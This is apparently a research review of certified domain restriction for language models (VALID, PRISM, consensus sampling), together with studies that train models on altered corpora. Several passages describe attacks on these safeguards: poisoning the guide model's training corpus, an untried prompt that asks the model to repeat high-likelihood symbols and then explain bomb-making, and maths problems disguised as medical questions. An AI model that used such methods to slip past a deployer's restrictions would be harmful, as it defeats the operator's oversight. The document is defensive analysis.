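In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) present a programming language for describing a distribution of prompts and drawing random tests from it. In one test, they concluded with 95% confidence that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information. They argue that statistical testing gives the strongest guarantees attainable for deployed systems. VALID is a partial exception because it changes what the system can return instead of testing it. Its guarantee therefore covers every prompt, but it applies only to each text separately.

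| Method | What it limits | Prompts covered | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| VALID (Emde and colleagues) | Probability of one exact text | All | G giving forbidden texts low likelihoods |
| Consensus sampling (Kalai and colleagues) | Total probability of unsafe responses | All | Several safe models with overlapping outputs |
| Nazeri and colleagues | Total probability of harmful responses | One at a time | A classifier of harm and many samples |
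| C-SafeGen (Kang and colleagues) | Risk as scored by a guardrail | Those like the calibration sample | The guardrail's accuracy |
| Lumos (Chaudhary and colleagues) | Frequency of a chosen behaviour | A specified distribution | How well that distribution matches real use |

An attacker could also loosen VALID's limit by slipping tax advice into G's training corpus, which could raise the likelihood G assigns to such advice. Consensus sampling offers some protection, because its guarantee holds as long as s of the models are safe, even if an attacker has tampered with the rest. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) addresses this kind of threat, building on a method that splits the training data into parts, trains a model on each and chooses the next token by a vote among the models. Changing one training example can affect only one vote, so a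 lead of 15 votes survives any seven changes. A deployer with a small single-domain corpus can take the simpler precaution of searching it for forbidden text before training G.

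## What the domain-certification experiments found

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare, computing newsgroups and medicine, and obtained very small bounds for most off-topic texts. The results were weaker for the worst text in a sample, responses the generalist model wrote itself, and medical questions in an unfamiliar format. In 2026 a second team tested the same medical guide against a wider range of off-topic text and found that a strict domain certificate left the system almost unable to answer medical questions.

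### The three systems

| Subject | Generalist model (L) | Guide model (G) | Out-of-domain test text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare | Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuned on the plays | 33.7M parameters | Film reviews, a language-understanding benchmark, an old Bible |
| Computing newsgroups | Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuned on the posts | 109.3M parameters | The other newsgroups and all the texts above |
| Medicine | Llama-3-8B | 184M parameters | SQuAD answers on non-medical subjects |

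Emde and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. They trained 10.4 million weights, or 0.4% of the total. For Shakespeare and the newsgroups, they split each 256-token passage in half, used the first half as the prompt and scored the second half as the response. For medicine, they used each question as the prompt and scored its answer.

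In most of the experiments, the scored responses came from a dataset, so L only had to assign them likelihoods. These responses are called reference answers below. The system had one attempt at each prompt (T = 1) unless stated otherwise.

None of the experiments involved an attack. The theorem already covers every prompt, so the experiments measure how small the bounds are and how many good answers the system loses to get them. Emde and colleagues describe, but did not try, one attack that they think might help a user. The user asks L to repeat a string of symbols to which G assigns a high likelihood, and then to explain how to build a bomb. The string would raise G's likelihood for the whole response. They consider success very unlikely because the attacker can see only whether a response passed and because G has never learned anything about bombs.

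### What a bound of 10⁻¹⁰ is worth

Emde and colleagues set the threshold k so that the system wrongly refused 10% of in-domain texts. At that threshold, 95% of the out-of-domain texts in each of the three experiments had an atomic certificate below 10⁻¹⁰.

Long texts are improbable even without a safeguard, so this number needs a comparison. The constriction ratio supplies it:

constriction ratio = certificate for L alone / certificate for the complete system M

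The numerator is the difficult part of the ratio. The only known certificate for an ordinary large model is 1, which would make every ratio enormous. Emde and colleagues instead use L's likelihood for the text after the ordinary prompt that accompanies it in the dataset. An attacker could probably find a prompt that makes the text more likely, so this baseline is too low and the true ratio is at least as large as the reported one.

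Suppose L gives an answer about geography a likelihood of 10⁻²⁰ after the usual question, and the certificate for M is 10⁻⁴⁴. Even the best attack on M is then 10²⁴ times less likely to produce that answer than the usual question put to L. This ratio is typical of the medical experiment, where the median was 10^24.2 and 99% of the off-topic reference answers had a ratio above 10^6.3.

With one attempt, the ratio has a simpler meaning that is useful for reading the later results. The certificate for M is 2^(kN) × G(y), so

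constriction ratio = L(y | x) / [2^(kN) × G(y)]

This ratio is greater than 1 exactly when log₂ [L(y | x) / G(y)] is greater than kN, which is the condition for rejecting text y after prompt x. The medical figures therefore also mean that the system rejected at least 99% of the off-topic reference answers. A ratio below 1 means only that the guarantee is looser than L's ordinary behaviour, not that M is more likely than L to produce the text.

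The ratio depends heavily on response length, since each token multiplies it again. The medians for Shakespeare and the newsgroups were higher than for medicine, but the responses were also longer. At the threshold that best separated the two kinds of newsgroup text, the median was about 10⁶⁰ over 128 tokens, or less than half an order of magnitude per token. The equivalent median for medicine was 10¹⁹, which is nearly a full order of magnitude per token for a 20-token answer. The medical guide may well have separated its texts more sharply, despite the lower median.

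The short SQuAD answers also made the medical results less clear. When Emde and colleagues matched the answers by length, the certificates became tighter for the off-topic answers and looser for the medical ones, which is what a deployer would want.

Constriction was strongest among the texts that L was most likely to produce, at least for Shakespeare and the newsgroups. The paper presents this as a strength of VALID, because those texts most need a limit. The result is welcome, but it is partly arithmetic, since L's likelihood is the numerator of the ratio and raising it raises the ratio unless G's likelihood rises too.

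Used only to detect off-topic reference answers, the medical system rejected 99% of them at k = 5.35 and only 1% of the medical answers. Emde and colleagues chose their thresholds on the same texts they used to measure performance, which slightly inflates the measured performance. The effect should be small with 1,000 medical answers but could matter for Shakespeare, where the test set is tiny.

### The worst text in the sample

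The 5% of texts that did not get below 10⁻¹⁰ determine the domain certificate, and lowering the certificate means refusing more good answers. For medicine, a certificate of 10⁻⁵ came with 15% false rejections. That certificate is much weaker than the one of about 10⁻⁹ that Emde and colleagues recommend for a service handling ten requests a second, although they call the result remarkable. At 10⁻⁵, the guarantee would allow such a service to return a given forbidden text up to about 3,150 times a year if every request were an attack aimed at producing that text.

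They then measured how certification affects accuracy on PubMedQA, where each test question has a yes, no or maybe answer and a longer written answer. One question is whether Fournier's gangrene is still dangerous. It counts as correct only if L picks "yes" and the system separately accepts the written answer, which calls the condition a surgical emergency.

L alone scored 73.4%. The score fell to 66.7% with a domain certificate of 10⁻⁵ and to 47.7% with 10⁻¹⁰, so the stricter certificate lost about a third of L's correct answers. On their project page, Emde and colleagues describe the system at 10⁻¹⁰ as still free enough to answer medical questions correctly. That is true of many questions, but few operators would accept a medical chatbot that refuses about a third of its correct answers.

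The score also does not measure how often a user would get a correct answer from the complete system, because the system accepts or rejects answers from the dataset, not answers that L wrote.

The results on MMLU-Med, a selection of medical and related subjects from the MMLU exam, were much weaker. Emde and colleagues report a score of 37.1% with a domain certificate of 1 and 14.1% with 10⁻¹⁰. The second score is below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, because each rejection counts as a wrong answer. Both scores replace erroneous ones in an earlier version of their work.

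The first score is more informative because it shows how far performance fell to reach a certificate of 1, which every model already has and which guarantees nothing. With a looser threshold, at which the median constriction ratio on off-topic text was only 10⁵, the system scored 65%. Tightening k until the worst sampled text had a bound of 1 lowered the score by about 28 percentage points, though it also raised the median constriction ratio on off-topic text to about 10²⁰.

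Emde and colleagues attribute the weak scores to the difference between exam answers and the research prose of PubMedQA. The choice of subjects may also have contributed. MMLU-Med includes college and high-school chemistry and high-school psychology, and a guide trained on medical abstracts could plausibly treat a chemistry answer as off-topic. Separate scores for each subject would help distinguish the two explanations.

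### When the generalist writes the responses

For medicine, Emde and colleagues also tested VALID as it would be used in practice, by giving Llama the questions from PubMedQA and SQuAD and scoring its replies. They report a median constriction ratio of 10⁴⁰ at the threshold that best separated the two groups, which looks far stronger than the 10¹⁹ for reference answers.

Their appendix gives a less flattering picture. It lists the ratios for three sizes of guide at several false rejection rates. In this table, each cell gives the tenth percentile and then the median, as powers of ten:

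| False rejection rate | 27M guide | 60M guide | 184M guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −246, −14 | −176, −3 | −198, −10 |
| 5% | −74, 12 | −42, 21 | −42, 18 |
| 10% | −29, 24 | −11, 35 | −8, 33 |
| 20% | −3, 43 | 1, 57 | 3, 50 |
| 50% | 11, 81 | 13, 96 | 15, 89 |

For the 184M guide at 10% false rejections, the tenth percentile was −8. A negative number means a ratio below 1, so at least a tenth of Llama's off-topic replies passed the test. At the same rate of false rejections, no more than 1% of reference answers passed. At 1% false rejections, the median was negative, so more than half of the off-topic replies passed. The main text reports only the strong median and doesn't mention the replies that passed.

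The median of 10⁴⁰ lies between the values for 10% and 20% false rejections. If the two sets of results come from the same replies, the best threshold for generated text rejects between 10% and 20% of good answers, compared with 1% for reference answers.

A likely reason is that the reference answers were too easy to tell apart, because they differ in style as well as subject. When Llama writes both, much of the difference in style disappears. The guide had also trained on Llama's medical answers, and may have learned phrases that Llama uses on every subject. Length accounts for some of the spread, since longer replies produce more extreme values in both directions.

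### Guide size and repeated attempts

The guides in the table differ more in the size of their transformer blocks than their names suggest, because embeddings take up most of the parameters in the smaller ones. The blocks have about 2.7 million parameters in the 27M guide, 10.6 million in the 60M guide and 84.9 million in the 184M guide.

The smallest guide was clearly worse than the other two. The 60M guide had the highest median at every false rejection rate. The largest guide, with 184M parameters, had a slightly better tenth percentile at rates of 10% and above, which is more relevant to a guarantee about bad cases. It also needed the fewest false rejections for a given domain certificate. Emde and colleagues conclude that larger guides probably work better, though they say the evidence is not strong.

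The paper also points out that a larger guide reaches the same false rejection rate with a lower k. That alone is little evidence of a better certificate, because the certificate depends on both k and the likelihoods the guide gives to off-topic text. A larger guide predicts medical text better, which allows a lower k, but it may also give off-topic text higher likelihoods. There was only one guide of each size, so the random seed could explain part of the small difference between the top two.

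Giving L more attempts reduces false rejections with less loosening of the certified bounds. With T = 5, the false rejection rate roughly halved for thresholds above k = 2, while the bounds became only five times looser. The benefit depends on L's replies varying, because at a temperature near zero L would give almost the same rejected answer every time.

If every medical question had an independent 20% chance of rejection on each attempt, five attempts would bring the rate down to 0.03%. The rate only halved, so the rejections must be concentrated on certain questions for which nearly everything Llama writes fails the test, and more attempts cannot help much with those.

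Extra attempts also make off-topic requests more likely to get an answer. If a tenth of Llama's replies to such requests pass, and passing is independent across attempts, the chance that at least one of five passes is 41%. The certificates for individual texts still hold. Emde and colleagues report how repeated sampling affects false rejections and the certificate, but not how many off-topic requests get an answer, which an operator would need to know before choosing T.

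### Specialist against generalist

A deployer with a guide trained only on medicine might use a small medical model as the chatbot instead of L. Emde and colleagues argue that such a model would be safe but much less capable, and they tested this on CharTask, the artificial sorting exercises. They could not test the guide itself because it had been trained to score responses without their prompts, so they used the same procedure to train another specialist on complete strings. They then gave this specialist and the generalist the openings of 1,000 test strings to finish. A string counted as valid if it had a random sequence, four different task letters and the correct result for the task.

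| Tokens in the prompt | Specialist, valid strings | Generalist, valid strings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.5% | 91.2% |
| 5 | 60.3% | 92.7% |
| 10 | 66.9% | 91.1% |

With 1,000 prompts, gaps of 24 to 32 percentage points are too large to be due to chance. The generalist produced more valid strings, but the two models differed in so many ways that the reason is unclear.

The specialist had 3 layers and a width of 48, while the generalist had 6 layers and a width of 192. By the usual formula, the specialist had about 83,000 parameters in its blocks and the generalist had 2.65 million, or 32 times as many. The generalist also had the advantage in training data, with four million strings to the specialist's one million and a broader range of text.

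The sampling temperature may have mattered as much as any of these. Emde and colleagues used 0.7 for the specialist and 0.2 for the generalist in their CharTask experiments. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 at each step and one wrong token 0.1. Sampling at 0.7 raises the correct token's probability to about 0.96, so the model gets 20 tokens in a row right 43% of the time. At 0.2, it gets all 20 right more than 99.9% of the time. If the comparison used those settings, the difference in temperature could have produced a gap larger than the one observed, even between two equally good models.

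The scoring may also have helped the generalist. The prompts often ended before the task letters, so the generalist could continue with any of the four tasks, and the published rule counts any task performed correctly. The specialist had learned only to sort, and sorting dozens of items is probably harder than adding one to each.

A better experiment would train both model sizes on three datasets: one million sorting strings, four million sorting strings, and one million strings for each of the four tasks. Every model would train for the same number of steps and generate text at the same temperature. Every prompt would include the task letters and ask for sorting. With five seeds for each combination, this would take 30 runs of very small models.

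Comparing the two model sizes on the same data would show the effect of size, and comparing the two sorting datasets would show whether more data helps. The mixed dataset contains as many sorting strings as the smaller sorting dataset, so comparing models trained on each would show whether training on other tasks improves sorting. If the larger specialist also produced about 92% valid strings, narrow training would not be the cause of the original gap.

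The mismatch in size matters less to a deployer, because few organisations can train an 8-billion-parameter medical model from scratch. Their realistic choice is between a small specialist and a large pre-trained model. But Emde and colleagues did not test a medical specialist as a chatbot, and on CharTask they measured L alone, not the complete system M, which would refuse some of L's valid strings. Llama very likely answers medical questions better than a GPT-2 model trained on PubMedQA, but the CharTask result adds little evidence for this.

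### A second team's test of the medical guide

In *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested the medical guide models that Emde and colleagues had released, again with Llama-3-8B as the generalist. This is a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who tested likelihood ratios on Llama 2. Their off-topic text was more varied: SQuAD answers, ChatGPT replies to real users, and synthetic conversations generated by a larger Llama model. They chose k on separate validation data, which avoids tuning on the test set.

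The guide detected off-topic text fairly well. It rejected 92.4% of the off-topic reference answers and 2.7% of the medical ones. When Llama wrote the responses, the guide rejected 90.5% of the off-topic ones and 9.4% of the medical ones. This agrees with the original appendix, in which about a tenth of generated off-topic replies passed at a similar false rejection rate. In a repeat of the Shakespeare experiment, the guide rejected 95.2% of off-topic text and 1.4% of Shakespeare.

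The medical detection figures may slightly overstate the guide's performance. Zhang and colleagues used the original VALID model to remove medical conversations from the synthetic part of their off-topic data. This would also have removed any off-topic conversations that the guide mistook for medical ones, so some of its errors may be missing from the test.

The domain certificates were far worse than in the original experiments:

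| Guide | No certificate | Certificate of 10⁻⁵ | Certificate of 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch, as reported by Emde and colleagues | 73.4% | 66.7% | 47.7% |
| Trained from scratch, as tested by Zhang and colleagues | 72.5% | 31.8% | 0.4% |
| Pre-trained, then fine-tuned to lower off-topic likelihoods | 72.5% | 65.5% | 45.1% |
| Pre-trained, then turned into a classifier | 72.5% | 72.4% | 72.4% |

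The scores are accuracy on PubMedQA. Llama scored about the same for both teams, so the difference comes from the certification. The most likely cause is the more varied off-topic text, because a single item to which the guide assigns a high probability is enough to ruin a domain certificate. The same thing happened with 1,000 real chatbot conversations from the public LMSYS-Chat-1M collection. The guide separated them from medical answers with an AUROC of 0.970, but any domain certificate below 1 required rejecting more than half of the good medical answers.

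This seriously weakens the original claim that the domain certificates are meaningful. A real forbidden set is wider than SQuAD, and a deployer who samples it more thoroughly will get a worse certificate from the same system. The atomic certificates for ordinary off-topic texts are unaffected.

Zhang and colleagues also retrained the guide on smaller samples of PubMedQA. With 20,000 examples, it did about as well on generated responses as the original did with 200,000 (AUROC 0.964 and 0.959), and with only 5,000 it still reached 0.948. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model trained from scratch needs far more data before it improves consistently. Alternatively, a few thousand examples may be enough to learn to tell medicine from other subjects. The best threshold for generated responses fell from 7.8 with 5,000 examples to 3.7 with 200,000, which suggests that the guide kept getting better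 at predicting medical text without getting better at telling it from other text.

Two harder tests used text that resembles medicine. In the first, Zhang and colleagues reversed the correct answers to PubMedQA questions and had Llama write convincing explanations for the false ones. The original guide separated the false answers from the genuine ones with an AUROC of 0.801, below the 0.841 of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with no special training. The 0.801 may overstate how well the guide detects factual errors, since Llama's prose could differ from that of the genuine answers.

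The second test used 100 mathematics problems disguised as medical stories. The original guide caught 86% of the problems while rejecting 17.1% of the medical answers. But Zhang and colleagues say that the problems easily tricked it, citing an F1 score of 0.482. (F1 combines the share of off-topic texts caught with the share of rejections that were justified.) That score is low mainly because the test seems to have had about ten medical answers for every disguised problem. With equal numbers, the same rates would give about 0.85. Some of the problems were dosage calculations, which users might reasonably expect a medical chatbot to answer.

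Zhang and colleagues propose an alternative, PRISM, which fine-tunes a pre-trained Llama model with 1 billion parameters on 20,000 medical and 20,000 off-topic examples. The best version is a classifier whose score replaces G's log-likelihood. The proof of the VALID bound does not require G to be a probability distribution, so a certificate for a single text remains valid with any fixed positive score.

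That flexibility makes the certificates harder to interpret. A score that was zero for every off-topic text in the test sample and huge for everything else would give a perfect domain certificate on that sample with no false rejections, but it would let through any of those texts with one word changed. PRISM is nothing like that extreme, and its two best versions also did well on conversations from collections they had not trained on. But PRISM is trained to give off-topic examples low scores, so a tiny bound on similar examples partly reflects that training. The original guide never trained on off-topic text, so its bounds on such text, though much weaker, are a fairer indication of how it would handle a subject nobody thought to include.

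## Other behaviour studied by changing the training corpus

The specialist and the generalist in the CharTask comparison differed in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of narrow training. Controlled rearing is meant to avoid this problem. Researchers train models with the same architecture and training recipe on two or more versions of a corpus, then compare the results. They have used the method with GPT-2 to study grammar, children's language and the brain's response to sentences. The findings are also relevant to guide models because they help to distinguish between what a small model learns from its corpus and what the same network would do with any text.

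### What retraining can establish

Language models tend to complete a sentence like "The capital of France is" more accurately when the two names, here "France" and "Paris", often appear together in the training data. But common pairs may also appear in clearer sentences or in more kinds of text, which could explain the difference. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) test whether co-occurrence is a cause. They take a copy of a model saved partway through training, edit the documents that contain both names, and repeat the next stretch of training. If the model then does worse than it did with the original documents, the edit is the likely cause. Their results indicate that co-occurrence was not the only cause of the model's success.

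Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, show how misleading observation can be, using artificial languages with exactly known rules. One of their generators produces either strings of the letter a or strings with an odd number of b's, and a single setting controls how often it chooses each kind. Changing that setting also changes the average length of the strings. If a model trained on few odd-b strings does badly on them, it may have had too few examples, the change in length may have hurt it, or the task may simply be hard for a transformer. The researcher wants to know

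E[performance | do(corpus has n examples)]

but observation gives

E[performance | corpus has n examples]

E means the average, and "do" means that the researcher sets the number of examples to n without changing the mix of generators. Observation gives extra weight to generators that naturally produce n examples, which may be easier or harder to learn for other reasons. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues devised a way to sample corpora with an exact number of examples. The observational and causal estimates differed in all their experiments, and across a large set of generators the two trends had opposite directions.

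Comparing two natural corpora has the same weakness if they differ in several ways at once. Researchers can match them by words, tokens, passes over the text or training steps, but rarely by all four. If one corpus is larger, training both models for the same number of passes gives the model on the larger corpus more steps, while training them for the same number of steps means the other model sees its text more times.

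These experiments also need several seeds. The object-tracking result of Vaira and colleagues changed direction with the seed both in their simplest model and in a 705-million-parameter GPT-2 trained on 37 million words. Their result on a grammar test is much more secure. Models trained on BabyLM, a dialogue-heavy mixture from a public challenge on training models with about as much language as a child hears, beat the *Britannica* models by 6 to 11 points in all 20 comparisons (ten pairs of models, two seeds each).

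*Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) reports on GPT-2 small models trained with three seeds on English with altered function words, such as "the" and "of". It avoids perplexity as a measure because the alterations change how predictable the text is. If an edit replaced every "the" with one of four words chosen at random, even a perfect model could give the right word a probability of only 25%. The paper instead uses BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. A model passes on a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. The experimenters applied each corpus's alterations to the test sentences and dropped any pair that became identical under an alteration from the test for every model.

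### Impossible languages

Noam Chomsky and others have argued that language models learn "impossible" languages, whose rules no human language could have, as easily as real ones. If so, they say, the models reveal nothing about human language. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, tested the claim by training GPT-2 small from scratch on altered BabyLM text, with five seeds for each version. They made three kinds of alteration:

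- Shuffles reorder the tokens in each sentence at random, by a fixed pattern for each sentence length, or within small windows.
- Reversals insert a marker at a random point and reverse either the tokens after it or the whole sentence.
- "Hop" languages replace verb endings with a singular or plural marker and place it four tokens or four words after the verb. In "They clean his very messy bookshelf", the plural marker comes after "bookshelf".

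Each kind had its own control. The control for the reversals, for example, used the same marker at the same point but kept the normal word order, so the marker's unpredictable position affected both versions.

Ordinary English had lower perplexity than all the shuffled languages throughout training. Random shuffles were hardest, followed by fixed patterns and then local shuffles, which were easier with smaller windows. The reversed and hop languages were much closer to their controls. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured similar gaps with GPT-2 in *Scaling Makes It Possible*. Perplexity was 84% above the control for random shuffles, 58% for a fixed pattern and 1% for full reversal. Most gaps were smaller in models with billions of parameters.

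Random shuffling provides the weakest evidence of a learning preference because it can make sentences harder to predict for any model. Ten different words can appear in about 3.6 million orders, so shuffling them can add up to 21.8 bits of uncertainty to a sentence. A fixed shuffle adds no uncertainty because each original sentence has exactly one altered version of the same length. An ideal model would give the two versions the same likelihood, so GPT-2's difficulty with fixed shuffles must come from the way it learns.

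Kallini and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 learns best when words that help predict each other are close together, as they usually are in human languages. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, offer a narrower explanation for the fixed shuffles. The shuffle pattern depends on sentence length, which is not available at the start to a model that processes text from left to right.

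The hop languages come closest to testing a grammatical rule. Models trained on each of the three versions learned where to expect the marker, but the control model, whose marker came directly after the verb, did best. Kallini and colleagues also swapped internal vectors between matching sentences with singular and plural subjects to find which vectors determined the marker. All three models handled agreement similarly, though the control model learned it earlier in training.

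Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, points out a flaw in this comparison. Human languages often link words that are far apart, but the links follow phrase structure instead of a count of words. The control removed both the counting and the distance, so either could explain why it was easier to learn. A better control would place the marker at the end of a phrase, about as far from the verb on average as the counting rule does.

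Later studies tested whether the results hold beyond English. Yang and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on natural and shuffled versions of translations of the same sentences in 12 languages, with three seeds per version. In 11 languages, the natural version had a lower average perplexity than every shuffled version at every checkpoint. In Italian, swapping neighbouring tokens gave a slightly lower perplexity than the original, but the difference was not significant. Perplexity did not cleanly separate natural from shuffled text across languages, since ordinary Russian, Turkish and Arabic all had higher perplexities than English shuffled in windows of three.

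Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, reached a more negative conclusion with nine languages and six alterations. The natural version was easier to learn in only 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would give. But this count ignores the size of each difference, and many of the learning curves almost coincided. The researchers also seem to have trained only one model per version, since they report 81 hours of computing at about an hour per run, which matches one run for each of nine versions of nine languages.

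The two sets of results conflict less than their conclusions do. Ziv and colleagues found that swapping neighbouring tokens made eight of the nine languages harder to learn, which agrees with Yang and colleagues' results. Full reversal and a swap of the first and third tokens most often failed to make a language harder. Kallini and colleagues also found that full reversal had little effect, and the swap leaves most of a sentence intact. Ziv and colleagues also used a different tokenizer and omitted the usual gradual rise in learning rate at the start of training. They accept that such choices could reverse the results but argue that a real preference for human languages should not depend on them.

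It remains puzzling that Wang and Ma found full reversal the hardest of their conditions, with a final loss up to 2.25 times that of natural English. They also moved a negation according to whether the sentence had an odd or even number of words, which made almost no difference on BabyLM text. Because they ran each condition only once, the reversal result needs repeating before it can outweigh the smaller gaps in the other studies.

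Overall, text is harder for GPT-2 to learn when an alteration separates words that normally appear close together. This is narrower than a general ability to tell human languages from impossible ones. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) stresses that models learned several of the impossible languages easily, which is a fair objection to claims of that general ability.

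### Simple stories, children's speech and mixed corpora

A simpler corpus can make a small model look much more capable. TinyStories, which Eldan and Li introduced in 2023, is a large set of machine-written stories in very simple English. Vaira and colleagues cite it as showing that models with fewer than 10 million parameters can write coherent English. A likely reason is that a narrow vocabulary and simple plots leave less to learn, so a small model has enough capacity for grammar and consistency. The stories are simple in several ways at once, so isolating the effect of vocabulary would require rewriting the same stories with a wider range of words.

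Memorisation may also help. Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, found that 15% of the TinyStories entries were duplicates. After a random split, 27% of the held-out stories also appeared word for word in the training set. A GPT-2 small model that Parra trained on the stories chose the grammatical sentence in only 64% of BLiMP pairs, where guessing gives 50%. A 58-million-parameter model that Vaira and colleagues trained on 10 million words of BabyLM text reached 70%. The two set-ups differ too much for a strict comparison, but a model can write fluent simple stories without a broad command of grammar.

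Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024), in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, asked whether children learn quickly because adults' speech to them is unusually good training data. They trained GPT-2 small on five corpora of about 29 million words each, with three seeds per corpus. Two of the corpora are CHILDES, which contains transcripts of real conversations with children, and TinyDialogues, which was inspired by TinyStories and contains conversations written by GPT-4. The grammar test, Zorro, uses sentence pairs like BLiMP's but with vocabulary suited to children. The last column shows how well the models' word similarity measures agree with human ratings.

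| Corpus | Grammar test | Word similarity |
|---|---|---|
| CHILDES | 78.3% | 0.24 |
| TinyDialogues | 78.5% | 0.42 |
| Wikipedia | 78.2% | 0.32 |
| Film and television subtitles | 81.0% | 0.38 |
| BabyLM mixture | 82.9% | 0.42 |

Real child-directed speech gave no advantage. Presenting it in order of the children's ages did not help either. The grammar score was 75.6% with the youngest first, 77.6% with the oldest first and 76.9% in random order. Feng and colleagues conclude that children probably have a more efficient way of learning rather than better data.

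The experiment shows only that transcripts of child-directed speech are not especially good training data for GPT-2. The transcripts contain errors, the average utterance has only about four words, and a child, unlike the model, also has sights, sounds and people to respond to. The ranking of the corpora also depends on the model. RoBERTa, which learns by filling in hidden words, scored 78.5% on grammar after training on TinyDialogues and no more than 63% after training on any of the other corpora.

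A later study, *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, trained nine GPT-2-style models for each of 16 children on 100,000-word samples of the speech recorded around that child. On average, the models predicted new speech from around the same child better than speech from around other children by 0.77 bits per word. Words that had not appeared in the training sample accounted for about 95% of this advantage, although they made up only 6% of the test words.

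The study also included a 5-gram model, which predicts each word by counting what followed the previous four. The 5-gram model and GPT-2 were both scored on how well training on one child's speech predicted another's, and their scores had a correlation of 0.91, so vocabulary and short phrases are enough to explain most of the pattern. The same baseline would be useful for guide models. If a 5-gram model trained on medical answers rejected tax advice almost as well as GPT-2 did, the guide's success would mostly come from detecting unfamiliar words and phrases.

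With the training total held at 100,000 words, drawing on 18 children instead of one improved prediction of pooled test speech by about 0.36 bits per word, based on the fitted trend. Grammar scores showed no clear change. Most of the gain in prediction may have come from the mixture's closer resemblance to the test speech.

In-context learning, the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt without changing the weights, may also depend on the mix of training text. Shin and colleagues (2022) trained versions of a Korean GPT-3-style model on different corpora and found that the source of the text mattered more consistently than its quantity. Combining two corpora could produce in-context learning even when neither did alone, and low perplexity did not guarantee in-context learning. A single-domain model may therefore predict its own domain well but still be unable to learn from examples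 in a prompt.

*A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models* (Misra and Kim, 2024) uses models trained on child-directed speech only to suggest experiments with children. Misra and Kim teach a model an invented verb, such as "pilk", in a single sentence, then measure how readily it accepts the verb in a different construction. They vary the first sentence to find which features affect the result, and use the findings to form hypotheses to test with children. The model does not have to learn as a child does, because the experiments with children would decide whether a hypothesis is right.

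### Comparing models with brain recordings

Activity inside a language model can help predict brain activity in someone reading or hearing the same sentences. Models trained on code also do this to some extent, which might mean the abstract structure of code resembles that of language. Parra tested this idea with 25 GPT-2 small models, five for each of five corpora: TinyStories, Python programs, C functions, the same functions as assembly code, and the same functions as machine code. All the models used one tokenizer, built from samples of all five corpora.

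For each sentence, Parra took the vector for the last token after every block of the model. A linear regression learned to predict brain responses from these vectors, and its score was the correlation between predicted and actual responses on sentences it had not been fitted to. Averaging over all 12 blocks avoided picking a favourable one afterwards. Three networks with random, untrained weights went through the same procedure. The scores are comparable only within a row:

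| Brain recordings | Untrained | Code models | TinyStories models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading sentences (Pereira-243) | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.122 |
| Reading sentences (Tuckute2024) | 0.274 | 0.266 | 0.325 |
| Listening to stories (Blank2014) | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.054 |
| Reading word by word (Fedorenko2016) | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

The untrained networks are an essential control. On Tuckute2024 they reached 84% of the TinyStories score, and the code models did no better, so a positive score for a code model is little evidence that training on code had an effect.

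The TinyStories models clearly beat the code models on the first two datasets but not on the other two. They also scored higher than every untrained network on the first two, but with only three untrained networks, the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The predicted order of Python, C, assembly and machine code did not appear in any of the 60 sets of block-by-block scores, so there was no sign that more abstract code helped.

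Parra checked several other explanations for the TinyStories advantage. Vocabulary coverage alone cannot explain it, because the Python and machine code models both scored near the untrained level, even though the Python corpus contained 98% of the words in the Pereira sentences and the machine code only 1%. Token frequency also fits poorly, since the average token in those sentences was more common in the assembly corpus than in TinyStories.

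Repetition of the training data is harder to rule out as an explanation. Every model for which Parra had logs trained for the same number of steps, which meant 6.8 passes over the Python corpus but only 0.35 over the assembly corpus. The fairest comparison is between TinyStories, with 1.2 passes, and C, with 1.0. The C models still averaged only 0.079 on Pereira-243, compared with 0.122 for TinyStories, so repetition is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

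The pseudoword control tested whether the models needed familiar words. Parra replaced each content word in TinyStories with an invented word, using the same replacement each time the original word appeared, and trained three new models. Their average score on ordinary English sentences from Pereira-243 was 0.115, compared with 0.107 for models trained on the original stories. In further tests, neither shuffling the words within sentences nor exchanging words of the same grammatical class caused a statistically detectable drop. With three seeds per condition, the tests could easily have missed a modest effect, but the results give little support to the idea that the advantage depends on word order.

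The pseudoword versions kept function words such as "the" and "of", which may account for part of the advantage, and replacing those words too would test this. TinyStories was also the only English corpus. Training models on encyclopaedia articles or news would show whether the advantage comes from English in general or from simple stories.

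## Domain restriction in larger models

The Shakespeare guide cannot explain how to file a tax return, whatever the prompt, because its training text doesn't cover the subject. Llama-3-8B almost certainly can, so a deployer who builds a medical chatbot on it has to suppress knowledge the model already has. An attacker then only has to get past that restriction, whereas they would have to supply the missing knowledge to a model that never learned the subject.

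Companies nearly always restrict a model after pre-training, and recent tests show how often those restrictions fail. Some researchers have instead tried to train larger models that never learn a subject, either by removing it from a broad corpus or by using only text written before a certain date.

### Restrictions added after training

The easiest way to restrict a model to one domain is with a system prompt, which is text containing instructions that the deployer places before the user's message. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, used system prompts to turn each of 20 open-weight models and six closed ones into 21 agents, including a bank helper, a medical scheduler and a human-resources helper. Each prompt listed what the agent should and should not do, gave it a standard reply to off-topic requests and included example refusals.

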